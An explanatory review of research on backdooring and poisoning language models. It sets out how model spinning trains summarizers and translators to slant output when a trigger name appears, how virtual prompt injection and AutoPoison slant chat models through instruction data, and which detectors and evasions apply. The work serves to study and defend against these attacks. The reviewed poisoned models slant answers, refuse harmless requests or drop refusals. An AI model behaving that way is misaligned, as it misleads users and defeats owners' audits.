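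The two models also need compatible vocabularies, since row 1,000 of the classifier's matrix must represent the same token as the summarizer's 1,000th probability. The BART summarizer and the RoBERTa classifiers in the experiments share a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. For other pairs, the attacker can build a conversion table. If one summarizer token corresponds to two classifier tokens, the table splits its probability equally between them. A full table for two vocabularies of 50,000 tokens takes around 14 GB of graphics memory, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also made a lighter version that uses only the first matching token.

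The lighter version works well when the vocabularies are similar. GPT-2 shares about 98% of its tokens with RoBERTa, but the German-English translator in the experiments shares only 40% and the Russian-English one 33%. For these translators, the conversion loses some content, which hurts both the translation and the slant.

### Putting the name into the training articles

The summarizer also has to learn when to apply the slant, so the attack copies each training pair and puts the trigger into the copy. In the preprint, the program replaces a random word of the article with the trigger and leaves the summary unchanged. This often makes the article ungrammatical. Because the trigger appears in thousands of articles but never in a summary, the model also learns not to mention it, which is no use to an attacker who wants to promote a name.

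The 2022 paper adds a method called smart replace, which finds a name that occurs in both an article and its summary and replaces it with the trigger everywhere. For example, if both texts say that Hill has opened a factory in Leeds and the trigger is "Mozilla", both are changed to say that Mozilla has opened it. The summary still matches the article, and the model learns to use the trigger in its summaries.

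Smart replace also produced more positive summaries than random replacement (65.3% against 60.5%), but ROUGE-1 was 0.3 points lower. For translation, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov kept random replacement because the name may take a different form in the other language. They suggest that a more elaborate program could insert the translated name.

Both methods keep the original summary in each triggered pair, changing at most a name, and add no praise. Someone who inspected the training data would find odd articles and swapped names but no slant.

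### Four terms in one loss

Training has to balance four aims. Let y be the reference summary for an ordinary article x, x\* the copy with the trigger, and ỹ its summary. Let z be the label the attacker wants from the classifier, such as "positive", and z̄ the opposite label. The full loss is

ℓ = α · L_main(x, y) + (1 − α) · L_meta(x\*, z) + (1/c) · [α · L_main(x\*, ỹ) + (1 − α) · L_meta(x, z̄)]

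L_main is the usual summarization loss, and L_meta is the classifier's loss on the pseudo-words. The number α balances the two tasks, and c reduces the weight of the two terms in square brackets, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call compensatory.

| Term | Article | What it rewards | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| α · L_main(x, y) | Ordinary | A summary like the reference | A generally worse summarizer |
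| (1 − α) · L_meta(x\*, z) | With trigger | A positive summary | A model that ignores the trigger |
| (α/c) · L_main(x\*, ỹ) | With trigger | A summary like the reference | Praise unrelated to the article |
| ((1 − α)/c) · L_meta(x, z̄) | Ordinary | A negative summary | Praise for everyone |

The three-word example shows why a triggered article needs a summarization term. Suppose the reference summary says "young", and the summarization term has k times the weight of the sentiment term. Training then tries to maximize

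m + k · log p(young)

"Hungry" is bad for both parts, so its probability falls to zero. When k is 0, the probability of "young" also falls to zero. When k is between 0 and 1, the best probability for "magnificent" is 1 − k. With k = 0.25, the model would write "magnificent" 75% of the time if it sampled words according to their probabilities. When k is 1 or more, it would never write "magnificent".

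In the full loss, k corresponds to α / (c(1 − α)), although the two real losses are on different scales. A larger c therefore strengthens the slant but reduces accuracy. As c approaches infinity, both compensatory terms vanish. These are the results for positive slant on BBC articles.

| c | ROUGE-1, ordinary | ROUGE-1, with trigger | Positive, ordinary | Positive, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
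| 1 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 21.7% | 43.1% |
| 4 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 40.9% | 58.6% |
| Infinite | 41.5 | 1.8 | 40.8% | 99.5% |

In the last row, the classifier rates nearly every triggered summary as positive, but a ROUGE-1 score of 1.8 means that the summaries share almost no words with the references, not even "the" or "in". With fixed values of α, the score was between 0.0 and 0.2. The model still summarizes ordinary articles well because the first term covers them, but without the third term, no part of the loss rewards it for summarizing triggered ones. The easiest way to get a positive rating is then to ignore the article, which turns the meta-backdoor into something like a conventional one.

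Too much compensation can also reveal the attack to an owner who measures average sentiment. At c = 1, the fourth term pushed ordinary summaries towards negative sentiment, so only 21.7% were positive, compared with 41.2% for the original model. The effect on triggered articles doesn't rise steadily between c = 4 and infinity, so some of the differences between settings are probably due to chance.

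The fourth term may be unnecessary. It is also missing from the last row, yet ordinary summaries there were no more positive than the original model's. The experiments on toxic language are a clearer test. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov kept the third term but left out the fourth, because the toxicity classifier has no "non-toxic" label to serve as z̄. Ordinary summaries scored 31.3% on general toxicity, the same as before the attack. The first term already trains the model to write normal summaries of normal articles, which is probably enough to keep the slant from spreading. The preprint does report that ordinary summaries become more positive as c grows, but in the 2022 results they only return to the original level.

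### Setting the balance automatically

A good value of α is hard to guess. At α = 0.99 and c = 4, the slant almost failed to appear, with 41.9% of triggered summaries positive. At α = 0.95, the figure was 71.1%.

For summarization, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) to set α during training. MGDA computes a gradient for each task and finds the task weights, summing to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. For example, if a model has only two parameters and the gradients are (3, 0) for summarization and (0, 1) for sentiment, the combined gradient is (3α, 1 − α), which is shortest at α = 0.1. A small training step using the resulting gradient, (0.3, 0.9), reduces both losses at the same rate. The task with the larger gradient gets less weight, which keeps it from dominating the update.

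The method came from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's earlier work on attackers who tamper with training code but never see it run, and so can't try several values of α and keep the best. An attacker who trains the model can do this, and the researchers simply fixed α at 0.9 for their text-generation experiments and 0.7 for translation.

### The attacker controls training

Model spinning requires more access than the attacks that poisoned translation models through web pages. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov state in the preprint that their attacker controls training. The attack attaches a classifier to the victim's model and adds terms to its loss, which someone who can only add sentence pairs to a dataset can't do. But an attacker can use a spun model to write slanted summaries and poison another model's data with them.

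In the 2020 code attack, the program creates even the triggered copies in memory, so an audit of the dataset would find nothing. Ordinary software tests might also miss the attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular machine-learning libraries checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

Someone who reads the training code carefully would have a better chance of spotting the attack. The sentiment classifier has 124.5 million weights, nearly as many as the 140-million-weight summarizer, and training a summarizer does not obviously require one. The extra calculations also slow training. Someone who downloads the finished model can't use these clues, because the model no longer contains the classifier.

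### Other meanings of "meta"

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same word for a different attack. Here "meta" refers to information about the input, such as its length, that triggers the backdoor. A Transformer must track the order of its tokens, so it also has information about how many there are. In one version, the backdoor activates once the input reaches 90 tokens, whatever the text is about.

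To check what the model was responding to, Wen and colleagues took texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers given to the model. Every input triggered the backdoor when the numbers were spaced three apart, as if the text were three times as long. With normal spacing, the model gave the attacker's label 24.2% of the time, about as often as that label would occur anyway.

Their attacker controls only data, and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91.4%. In the basic experiments, the triggered model gives a news article a fixed and usually wrong label, which makes the attack a conventional backdoor by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition. A single attack could fit both terms, because one describes the trigger and the other the output. An example would be a chatbot that begins to praise a product once a conversation grows long.

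In *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), an attack on speech classifiers, "meta" stands for meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so it can learn new ones quickly.

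## How well model spinning worked, how it spreads and how it is detected

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran most of their tests on the BART summarizer with XSum, a collection of BBC articles, each with a short summary. They trained on 204,045 articles and tested on 11,332, usually with "Bolshevik" as the trigger. The spun model summarized each test article twice, once as written and once with a name replaced by the trigger, and they compared the two summaries. They also gave the altered article to an unattacked model to check whether the new name changed the tone by itself.

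When articles contained the trigger, 65.3% of the spun model's summaries were positive, compared with 41.2% of the original model's, and ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 40.2. On articles without the trigger, both figures stayed close to the original model's, so an owner who tested the model only on those articles would see nothing wrong.

The slant may not account for all of the lost accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2021 preprint, replacing a random word with the trigger lowered an unattacked model's ROUGE-1 from 41.6 to 41.0.

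### Six slants on the same news

The same method worked with other classifiers. Two of the attacks used an entailment classifier, which judges whether one text implies another, to favour summaries that imply "success" or "disaster".

| Attacker's goal | Original model | Spun model, with trigger | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.2% | 65.3% | +24.1 |
| Negative | 58.8% | 73.6% | +14.8 |
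| Toxic | 31.3% | 48.9% | +17.6 |
| Insulting | 8.0% | 21.4% | +13.4 |
| Implies "success" | 14.6% | 43.4% | +28.8 |
| Implies "disaster" | 9.3% | 47.6% | +38.3 |

One published example is a report about voters in Livingston, a Scottish town in a former mining area. The original model's output described the town as home to some of the country's last mining communities. The positively spun model's output described "a strong sense of optimism about the future", and the negatively spun model's output described people as disappointed by a lack of progress in mining.

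The article partly supports both summaries. One politician praises the town for "bouncing back", and another complains about the Scottish government's record. But the mines have closed, according to the article, so the negative summary's complaint about progress in mining is wrong. The positive summary places the area on the River Clyde, which the article never mentions. Despite their slant and these errors, both summaries scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the original model's (37.3 and 35.7, compared with 32.1).

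The entailment results look the strongest but may be the least informative about propaganda. Both published "success" summaries contain the word "success", and one calls the lion's escape "a success story". Using the word is probably the easiest way to score well with the classifier, but it wouldn't persuade many readers.

A more general problem is that each model was evaluated with the same classifier used to train it. The model may have learned that classifier's quirks, and its output might appear less slanted by another measure. Classifiers differ even on the original model's output. In a separate experiment with GPT-2, one sentiment classifier rated 48.3% of it as positive and another rated 39.6%. The toxicity classifier labelled 31.3% of ordinary BBC-style summaries as toxic, which is hard to believe, so the change in that row of the table is more informative than the level. Bagdasaryan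 and Shmatikov left tests with human readers to future work.

### Patents, conversations and other news

The attack's success varied widely between datasets. When most of a dataset's summaries are already positive, the attack can add few more, so the last column below gives the gain as a share of the summaries that were not positive to begin with. This calculation assumes that the trigger never made a positive summary negative.

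| Dataset | Texts | Positive, original model | Positive, spun, no trigger | Positive, spun, with trigger | Share of the rest made positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BBC news | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% | 41% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | News | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 20% |
| SAMSum | Short conversations | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% | 49% |
| BIGPATENT | US patents | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% | 49% |
| Newsroom | News from 38 publishers | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% | 5% |

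The attack clearly failed on Newsroom. Positive summaries rose by only 2.5 points, yet ROUGE-1 fell by 3.7, the largest loss of the five models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't explain why. The model may have trained too little. At four articles per step, its 100,000 steps covered about 400,000 articles, or 40% of the training set, whereas the XSum model trained on each article almost four times. However, the CNN/Daily Mail and patent models also trained for 100,000 steps and learned more of the slant.

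In the patent summarizer, the trigger raised the share of positive summaries by only 8.1 points over the original model, but without the trigger the share fell by 39.3 points. The likely cause is the part of the loss that discourages positive summaries of ordinary inputs. Most patent summaries were positive before the attack, so there were many for training to change. Summaries of the attacker's product would stand out mainly because the others had become less positive, and an owner who checked average sentiment would notice the drop.

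GPT-2, which continues a text instead of summarizing it, showed a milder version of the same side effect. The original model's continuations were positive 48.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the spun model with the trigger and 34.8% without it. Perplexity on triggered text rose from 26.3 to 29.4. A continuation doesn't have to match a source text, which may be why the slant was so strong. The slant was also crude, and a published continuation of the lion story uses "fantastic" three times in a few sentences, once to describe the president's "protection measures".

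Translation leaves much less room to change the sentiment without making the output less accurate. One translation, for example, described an escaped lion as "disgraced". For German-English, the share of translations with the attacker's chosen sentiment rose from 31.2% to 53.6%, but BLEU on triggered sentences fell from 39.4 to 32.1. For Russian-English, the share rose from 34.5% to 48.1%, and BLEU fell from 29.7 to 25.2.

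Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the loss partly to the short texts, in which changing one word can alter the meaning. The randomly placed triggers and poorly matched vocabularies may also have contributed, but the figures don't show how much each cause contributed. The 7.3-point drop means the attack on German-English did not preserve the main task very well. The owner could still miss the attack, because BLEU did not change on sentences without the trigger.

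### When the trigger doesn't work

On XSum, about 35% of the triggered summaries were still not positive. Some of the articles were too grim for a positive summary, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that the strength of the slant depends on where the trigger name appears in the article. The attack is meant for articles written by other people, so the attacker can't choose that position. They don't say in the paper how many failures each reason explains. In the preprint, they also mention summaries that break down into a string of positive words unrelated to the article.

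The choice of trigger made a large difference, though not in an obvious way. The researchers tried 15 triggers, including common words, rare words, pairs of words and invented names. Between 62.8% and 70.7% of summaries were positive with eight of them, and between 49.6% and 52.5% with the other seven.

How common a name is doesn't explain the split, since "Twitter" and "Mozilla" are in the stronger group while "United Nations" and "Minsky" are in the weaker one. The stronger group also lost more accuracy, with ROUGE-1 falling by 1.5 to 2.4 points, compared with less than one point in the weaker group. Training seems to have settled on one of two balances between accuracy and slant, but with one result per name, it's impossible to tell whether the result depended on the name or on chance.

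More training seems to favour accuracy over slant. With "Twitter" as the trigger, the preprint reports that the positive share fell from 69% after 200,000 training steps to 49% after 300,000, while ROUGE-1 on triggered articles recovered to 41.8. The longer run ended up close to the weaker group. An attacker who wants a strong slant therefore has to stop training early enough and accept slightly worse summaries.

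Common names were no harder to attack than rare ones with model spinning, although they were harder to attack in the translation models that Xu and colleagues poisoned. XSum contains real articles that mention Twitter and have ordinary summaries. But in model spinning the attacker controls training and makes a copy of every article with the trigger inserted, so the copies vastly outnumber the real mentions.

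The test may also be too easy, because the triggered test articles were ordinary articles with a name swapped in, just like the training copies. Real articles about Twitter discuss it throughout, and in the training loss they counted as ordinary articles that should not receive praise. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their translation backdoor on real tweets that already contained the trigger. A similar test of a spun summarizer would show whether its summaries praise the target when the input is the kind of article that matters to the attacker.

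Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's results don't support their expectation that newer and larger models will produce better spin. In one comparison, a BART model with 406 million weights gave positive summaries of 61.0% of triggered articles, while the 140-million-weight model did so for 65.8%. The larger model wrote more accurate summaries, but it also lost more accuracy when the trigger appeared, with ROUGE-1 falling from 45.1 to 42.9.

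### Passing the slant to another model

An attacker who spins a model can publish its slanted text directly, for example through a social media account that posts news summaries. The attacker can also try to slant a model that someone else trains. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three ways to do this, each intended to make a model summarize BBC articles positively. An unattacked model's summaries were positive 41.2% of the time and had a ROUGE-1 score of 41.7.

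| What the attacker supplies | What the victim does | Positive, no trigger | Positive, with trigger | ROUGE-1, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned articles and summaries | Fine-tunes a clean model on them | 43.3% | 53.7% | 40.6 |
| A spun pre-trained model | Fine-tunes it to summarize | 40.8% | 47.6% | 38.1 |
| A spun summarizer | Fine-tunes it on clean summaries | 41.0% | 44.8% | 41.4 |

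Poisoned data worked best. The attacker put the trigger into all 204,045 training articles, had a spun model summarize them, and discarded every summary that scored below 0.5 for positive sentiment on the classifier or below 30 on ROUGE-1. The attacker added the remaining 79,960 pairs to the original dataset. The victim trained a new model on this data in the normal way, with no sentiment classifier and no change to the loss, and the new model showed about half of the spun model's slant.

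This removes the need to control the victim's training, but the attack used a lot of poisoned data. The 79,960 added pairs make up about 28% of the combined 284,005, whereas Chen and colleagues needed only 0.02% to plant a slur in a summarizer. A slant is harder to teach than a fixed word, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report no results for smaller amounts, so their result doesn't show how much poison is necessary. An attacker could supply this much by distributing a whole dataset, but not by publishing a few web pages.

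The poisoned data would also be easy to spot. Each poisoned article is almost identical to a clean article in the same dataset, so a program that removes near-duplicates might catch most of them. A word count would show a single name in more than a quarter of the articles. The attacker could use different articles and several triggers to avoid these checks, but nobody has measured how well the slant would then transfer.

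Supplying a pre-trained model is harder because the attacker doesn't know what the victim will use it for. The attacker continues BART's pre-training, in which the model fills in hidden words, on a different news collection and adds the sentiment classifier. The ordinary pre-training loss covers only the hidden words, so if the classifier were applied to the whole output, the model could fill the other positions with praise without increasing that loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the model quickly degenerated in this setup, so they applied the classifier only to the hidden words.

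After the victim fine-tuned the model to summarize, 47.6% of triggered summaries were positive. This was an increase of 6.4 points, about a quarter of the increase in the direct attack. ROUGE-1 on triggered articles fell by 3.6 points, more than twice as much as in the direct attack. An attacker would gain little from this unless a small bias across a very large number of summaries were enough.

The third route left the least slant. The victim downloaded a spun summarizer and fine-tuned it on clean XSum data, which removed about 85% of the original gain in positive summaries. After fine-tuning, 44.8% of triggered summaries were positive. The remaining gain of 3.6 points is probably not chance, because the positive share on ordinary articles stayed between 40.0% and 41.6% in all 15 models from the trigger experiment.

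The 2021 preprint treats a very similar result as a defence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that 50,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data reduced the positive share to 45%. They argue that a spun model is easy to repair because it never learned to summarize badly, so training on correct summaries moves it back towards its original behaviour. They also found that fine-tuning reached 45% in only 5,000 steps if they first set a random 10% of the model's attention weights to zero. These weights control how a Transformer combines information from different tokens.

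For a user, this result seems more useful as a defense. Someone with a good set of clean summaries can remove most of the slant without knowing the trigger or even that there is one. But the victim in these experiments had the same collection of BBC articles as the attacker. A small company with a few thousand summaries on another subject might remove much less.

### Trying out a list of names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a detector for people who can only send texts to a model and read its replies. Users don't need to know what slant the attacker chose, but they do need a list of names that might be triggers.

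The program first runs the summarization model on a set of test articles. Then, for each name on a list of candidates, it inserts the name into every article and runs the model again. A separate model turns each summary into an embedding, and the program measures the distance between the embeddings of each article's summaries with and without the name. The average distance over all articles shows how strongly the name affects the output.

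Any name will change some summaries a little, so the program looks for one that changes them far more than the others do. It measures the normal spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. If x is a name's average distance and M is the median over all names, its score is

(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The program flags any name that scores above 2.24.

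Suppose six names have average distances of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.40. The median is 0.125. The distances from the median are 0.025, 0.015, 0.005, 0.005, 0.015 and 0.275, and the median of these is 0.015. The last name therefore scores

0.275 / (1.4826 × 0.015) ≈ 12.4

and the name at 0.14 scores only 0.7. The ordinary mean and standard deviation would have missed the outlier. The 0.40 raises the mean to 0.167 and the standard deviation to 0.115, so its own score would be about 2.0, below the threshold. A single extreme value hardly affects the median or the MAD.

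The researchers tested the detector on three summarizers with different slants, each with "Twitter" as the trigger. The list contained 40 names of large American companies, each a single token in BART's vocabulary. The detector correctly flagged "Twitter". "Facebook" also scored high, probably because the model represents the two names in similar ways.

The "Facebook" result could help a defender, since it suggests that a list may expose a backdoor even if it contains only a name closely related to the trigger. It also means the backdoor may affect companies the attacker never chose. But the result covers only one pair of very similar companies, and nobody has checked how closely related a name has to be.

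### Where the list runs out

The detector's main weakness is its list of candidate triggers, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge. They argue that a trigger has to be a name or word that occurs naturally, because an attacker who could insert a nonsense string into the articles could slant the articles directly. This narrows the search only slightly. The names of new products and unknown politicians are the least likely to be on a defender's list.

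Testing a long list of names takes a lot of computation. Running 40 names on all 11,332 XSum test articles requires about 450,000 summaries, and 10,000 names would require 113 million. A defender could use fewer articles per name, since an average over a few hundred should reveal a strong trigger, though a weak one would be harder to separate from the noise.

Longer lists also produce more false alarms at a fixed threshold. If a clean model's distances followed a normal distribution, each name would have a chance of about 1.3% of scoring above 2.24. With 40 names, the detector would flag at least one in about 40% of clean models. With 10,000 names, it would flag about 125 in every clean model. A defender could raise the threshold and still catch a trigger that scores 12, but one that scores 3 would be hard to distinguish from the false alarms. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give no false-alarm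 rate, and three models with the same trigger are too few to choose a better threshold.

The three test models also came directly from the attacker. After a victim fine-tunes a spun summarizer on clean data, the trigger changes far fewer summaries, so the detector might miss it. A miss would then matter less, because the remaining slant is small.

An attacker who knows about the detector can train the model to keep its summaries similar with and without the trigger. The summarization term for triggered articles already does this, but giving it more weight weakens the slant. In every setting that kept ROUGE-1 above 41 on triggered articles, at most 45.4% of summaries were positive, only slightly more than the original model's 41.2%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that evasion makes the attack less effective.

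That argument is reasonable, but it uses ROUGE as a proxy for the distance the detector measures. An attacker could try to reduce that distance directly, perhaps by changing only one adjective in the summary. An attacker could also use a trigger that requires two names in the same article. The detector inserts one name at a time, so it would detect an effect only in articles that already contained the other.

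Methods that examine a model's internal activity may be better at detecting combined triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a chat model that gives left-leaning answers only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. The paper's detector flagged unusual internal activity for each of these conditions separately, without being given either in advance.

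### Other detectors on a spun model

Sun and colleagues' backward score measures how likely the input is given the output, and it needs no list of names. Neither they nor Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried it on a spun model, so what follows is inferred from how the score works.

This method would probably miss most spun summaries. A positive summary of the Livingston article still mentions Livingston and West Lothian, so the article remains about as likely given that summary as given a neutral one. Dividing by the article's length shrinks any difference further. Suppose the slanted summary lowers the log probability of a 400-token article by 12 compared with a neutral summary. The score would be 12/400, or 0.03, which is below the 0.1 for the harmless rewording of a question in the earlier example.

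The score should work better when the attack damages the content. The spun German-English translator lost 7.3 BLEU points, and its inputs were short, so a missing or altered word would count for more. The extreme version of the spun summarizer would be even easier to catch because its output shared almost no words with the reference summaries, but a reader would notice that without the score.

The name detector has an advantage here because it averages over thousands of articles. A slightly warmer tone in one summary doesn't show that a model is spun, since a clean model might also have written it, but the same change in most summaries that mention one company is much stronger evidence.

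CleanGen, the defence that compares each token's probability with that in a reference model, might catch some spun words as they are generated. A clean summarizer would hardly ever call a lion "badass", so the word's probability in a spun model should exceed CleanGen's limit of 20 times the reference probability. A modest preference for "optimism" over "concern" might not exceed it, and leaving out an unflattering fact might never produce a suspicious token. In tests on chat models, Das and colleagues found that CleanGen brought negatively slanted Llama-2 models close to their original tone with little loss on a general knowledge test, but it required keeping two models in memory.

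Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the largest later test of model spinning in *CLIBE*. They trained 160 language models to turn toxic when a trigger appeared, including 40 with 1.3 billion weights, so the attack is not limited to small summarizers. Their scanner works without a ready-made list of candidate triggers, which they say may be unrealistic to expect. It caught 80% to 100% of the spun models, depending on the type, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. However, it needs access to the model's weights. It also needs a toxicity classifier, so the defender has to guess the kind of slant, though not the trigger name.

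A detector that works well on other poisoned summarizers may also miss spun ones. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studied summarizers, including BART, that had learned from poisoned data to behave badly on all articles. Its test makes small changes to an article's opening sentences, such as typos or synonyms, and measures how much more often the summary leaves those sentences out. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive as clean ones, and the test separated the two groups without error. But a spun model summarizes articles without the trigger almost exactly as a clean model does, so it would probably pass unless the test articles happened to contain the trigger.

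## Slanting chat models through instruction data

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker either controlled the victim's training or supplied more than a quarter of the data. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) slanted a chat model by replacing 1% of its instruction-tuning examples, and on one topic replacing 0.1% was nearly as effective. Instruction tuning is the fine-tuning stage that uses pairs of instructions and good answers to teach a language model to answer requests.

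### An instruction that nobody typed

The attacker picks a trigger scenario, such as any discussion of Joe Biden, and a virtual prompt, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." If a user then asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the model answers as if the request had ended with the attacker's sentence. Let X_t be the set of instructions that fit the scenario, p the virtual prompt and ⊕ the joining of two texts. For any instruction x, the attacker wants the model M to give

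M(x) = a response to x ⊕ p, if x is in X_t

M(x) = a response to x, otherwise

In ordinary prompt injection, the attacker has to get the malicious sentence into the input, for instance by hiding it in a web page the model reads. Here p never appears in the input, and an honest user sets off the attack just by asking about the topic. The training data doesn't contain p either, so the model has to learn from examples both what to do and when to do it.

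The attack is a meta-backdoor because many different answers would suit the attacker as long as they share the slant. Fendley and colleagues describe the virtual prompt as a "meta-task". An instruction can also specify behaviour that no ready-made classifier measures. Yan and colleagues used the same method to make a model add a harmless line to Python programs. They also used it for a benign purpose, making a model reason step by step, which raised its accuracy on school maths problems from 5.5% to 15.5%.

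### A teacher model writes the slant

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had no slanted summaries to train on, and they thought generating them would be circular because it would take a model that could already write them. By 2023, such models were easy to rent. The attacker wants the slant in a model that other people use, but a rented model slants its answers only for the person who instructs it to.

Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write varied questions about the topic. They added the virtual prompt to each question and sent both to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that served as the teacher. The virtual prompt asked for a sentiment "subtly more negative" where appropriate. They then deleted the virtual prompt and paired the original question with the slanted answer, so anyone who inspected the data would find a normal question and a fluent reply.

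The victim model was Alpaca, a Llama model fine-tuned on 52,002 instruction examples. Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of those examples with poisoned ones and ran Alpaca's usual training script. The same teacher model wrote both the clean and the poisoned answers, which should help the poisoned ones blend in.

### What 520 examples did

Each model answered 200 new questions per topic. ChatGPT rated the sentiment of every answer towards the topic from −5 to +5, and scores below zero counted as negative.

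| Model with 7 billion weights, or teacher | Negative on Joe Biden | Negative on OpenAI | Negative on abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Clean Alpaca, virtual prompt typed in | 11.0% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Poisoned Alpaca | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
| Teacher, virtual prompt typed in | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% |

The poisoned model was more negative than a clean model explicitly instructed to be negative. Alpaca isn't very good at following an extra instruction about tone, but it readily learned the tone from examples.

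Yan and colleagues suggest that negative poisoning shifted answers about OpenAI much more than answers about abortion because pre-training data contains far more discussion of abortion, which makes the model's existing stance harder to override. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned as much slant as the teacher put into the examples, since the last two rows show that it came within five points of the teacher on every topic. The results for positive slant also fit this explanation better. Positive answers on abortion rose from 35.5% to 73.0%, a larger change than in the negative direction, so Alpaca's stance on abortion was not especially fixed. On Biden and OpenAI, the clean model was already positive more than 80% of the time and had less room to change.

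The slant lowered the quality of the answers, which GPT-4 rated on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3 for questions about Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. Ratings of the teacher model's answers about Biden fell by about as much when it followed the virtual prompt, so the loss seems to come from the slant rather than from damage done by the poisoned training. The rating for general instructions hardly changed (5.1 against 5.0), so an owner who tested only those would not notice the problem.

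Some slanted answers would be hard to fault even on the topic the attack targets. In one published example, a user asks for Biden's position on gun violence. The poisoned model lists much the same proposals as the clean one, then adds that many critics think Biden has not done enough. GPT-4 scored this answer 7 and the clean one 8.

The attack also worked with far fewer poisoned examples. For questions about Biden, 52 examples raised the share of negative answers to about 40%, and 26 examples raised it to 26%. Using more than 520 did not raise the share further, probably because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, can't be answered with a slant.

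Balanced answers on the same topic weaken the attack. Alpaca's original data mentions Biden in only seven instructions. With 260 poisoned examples, 44.5% of the answers were negative, but adding 260 unbiased examples about Biden cut this to 21.5%, and adding 520 cut it to 13.0%. In Xu and colleagues' translator, the malicious phrase went from almost never appearing to almost always appearing as the balance of clean and poisoned examples changed. The change is more gradual in the chat model, perhaps because each question calls for a different answer, so the slant doesn't depend on a single word. A developer could add unbiased examples as a defence, but would have to guess which of many controversial topics to cover.

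Planting a fixed line of code was harder than planting an opinion. The attack needed about 260 poisoned examples to have any effect, and with 520 the line appeared in 39.6% of Python answers. The line could go anywhere in a program and had nothing to do with the task, so the model had no stable pattern to learn. How hard a fixed string is to teach compared with a slant therefore depends on how well the string fits its surroundings.

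### Where the topic ends, and what to call the attack

Yan and colleagues tested whether each attack also affected answers on nine topics related to its target. After the attack on Biden, the share of negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and the share about Donald Trump rose from 35.5% to 36.0%. The attack on OpenAI had the largest such effect, raising the share for its competitor DeepMind from 6.2% to 11.5%, or about ten more answers.

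Topic boundaries aren't always this sharp. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained the newer Llama-3.1-8B to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained one of several names for Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama then also worked as triggers, up to 97% of the time. The model had apparently learned "prominent American politician" as the trigger, perhaps because little in the training data favored a narrower one.

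In the 2023 experiment, clean Alpaca was negative about Trump in 35.5% of its answers, not far below the poisoned model's 44.5% for Biden. An auditor who saw only the answers could not tell which slant someone had planted and which the model had picked up from ordinary text.

In a footnote, Yan and colleagues say that their attack is strictly a "targeted poisoning attack" and that they use "backdoor" loosely. In most backdoor research, the attacker adds a trigger that doesn't change the input's meaning, whereas the trigger in their attack is a topic, which is part of that meaning.

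Using a topic as the trigger affects which defences can work. A tester can ask about the capital of Peru with and without "Quartz ledger:" and compare the answers, but removing Biden from a question about Biden changes the question. ONION deletes words that look out of place, and such a question has none. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's detector, which inserts names into unrelated articles, would instead need matched questions about different people, and even an unslanted model would answer those differently. A company that scans only for trigger phrases could therefore pass a slanted model as free of backdoors.

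### Hiding the instruction behind random questions

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced a similar attack, AutoPoison, at about the same time. A stronger model again writes the answers under a hidden instruction, but the attacker attaches that instruction to random examples from the dataset. In the main test, the attacker wanted the poisoned model to mention McDonald's. Asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one poisoned model listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea. The attack isn't a backdoor because it has no trigger, and any request can produce the name.

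AutoPoison's poisoned answers are fairly fluent. They had a perplexity of 4.86, compared with 3.90 for clean answers and 7.38 for answers with "at McDonald's" inserted at random. Another version of the attack made the model refuse harmless requests and give plausible reasons. The poisoned answers in that version had a perplexity of 3.68, lower than the clean data, so a filter that removed the least fluent examples would tend to keep them.

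Yan and colleagues also ran AutoPoison with their own virtual prompts and the same number of poisoned examples. AutoPoison made 10.5% of answers about Biden negative, compared with 44.5% for their method. For OpenAI the rates were 34.5% and 72.0%, and for abortion they were 22.0% and 32.0%.

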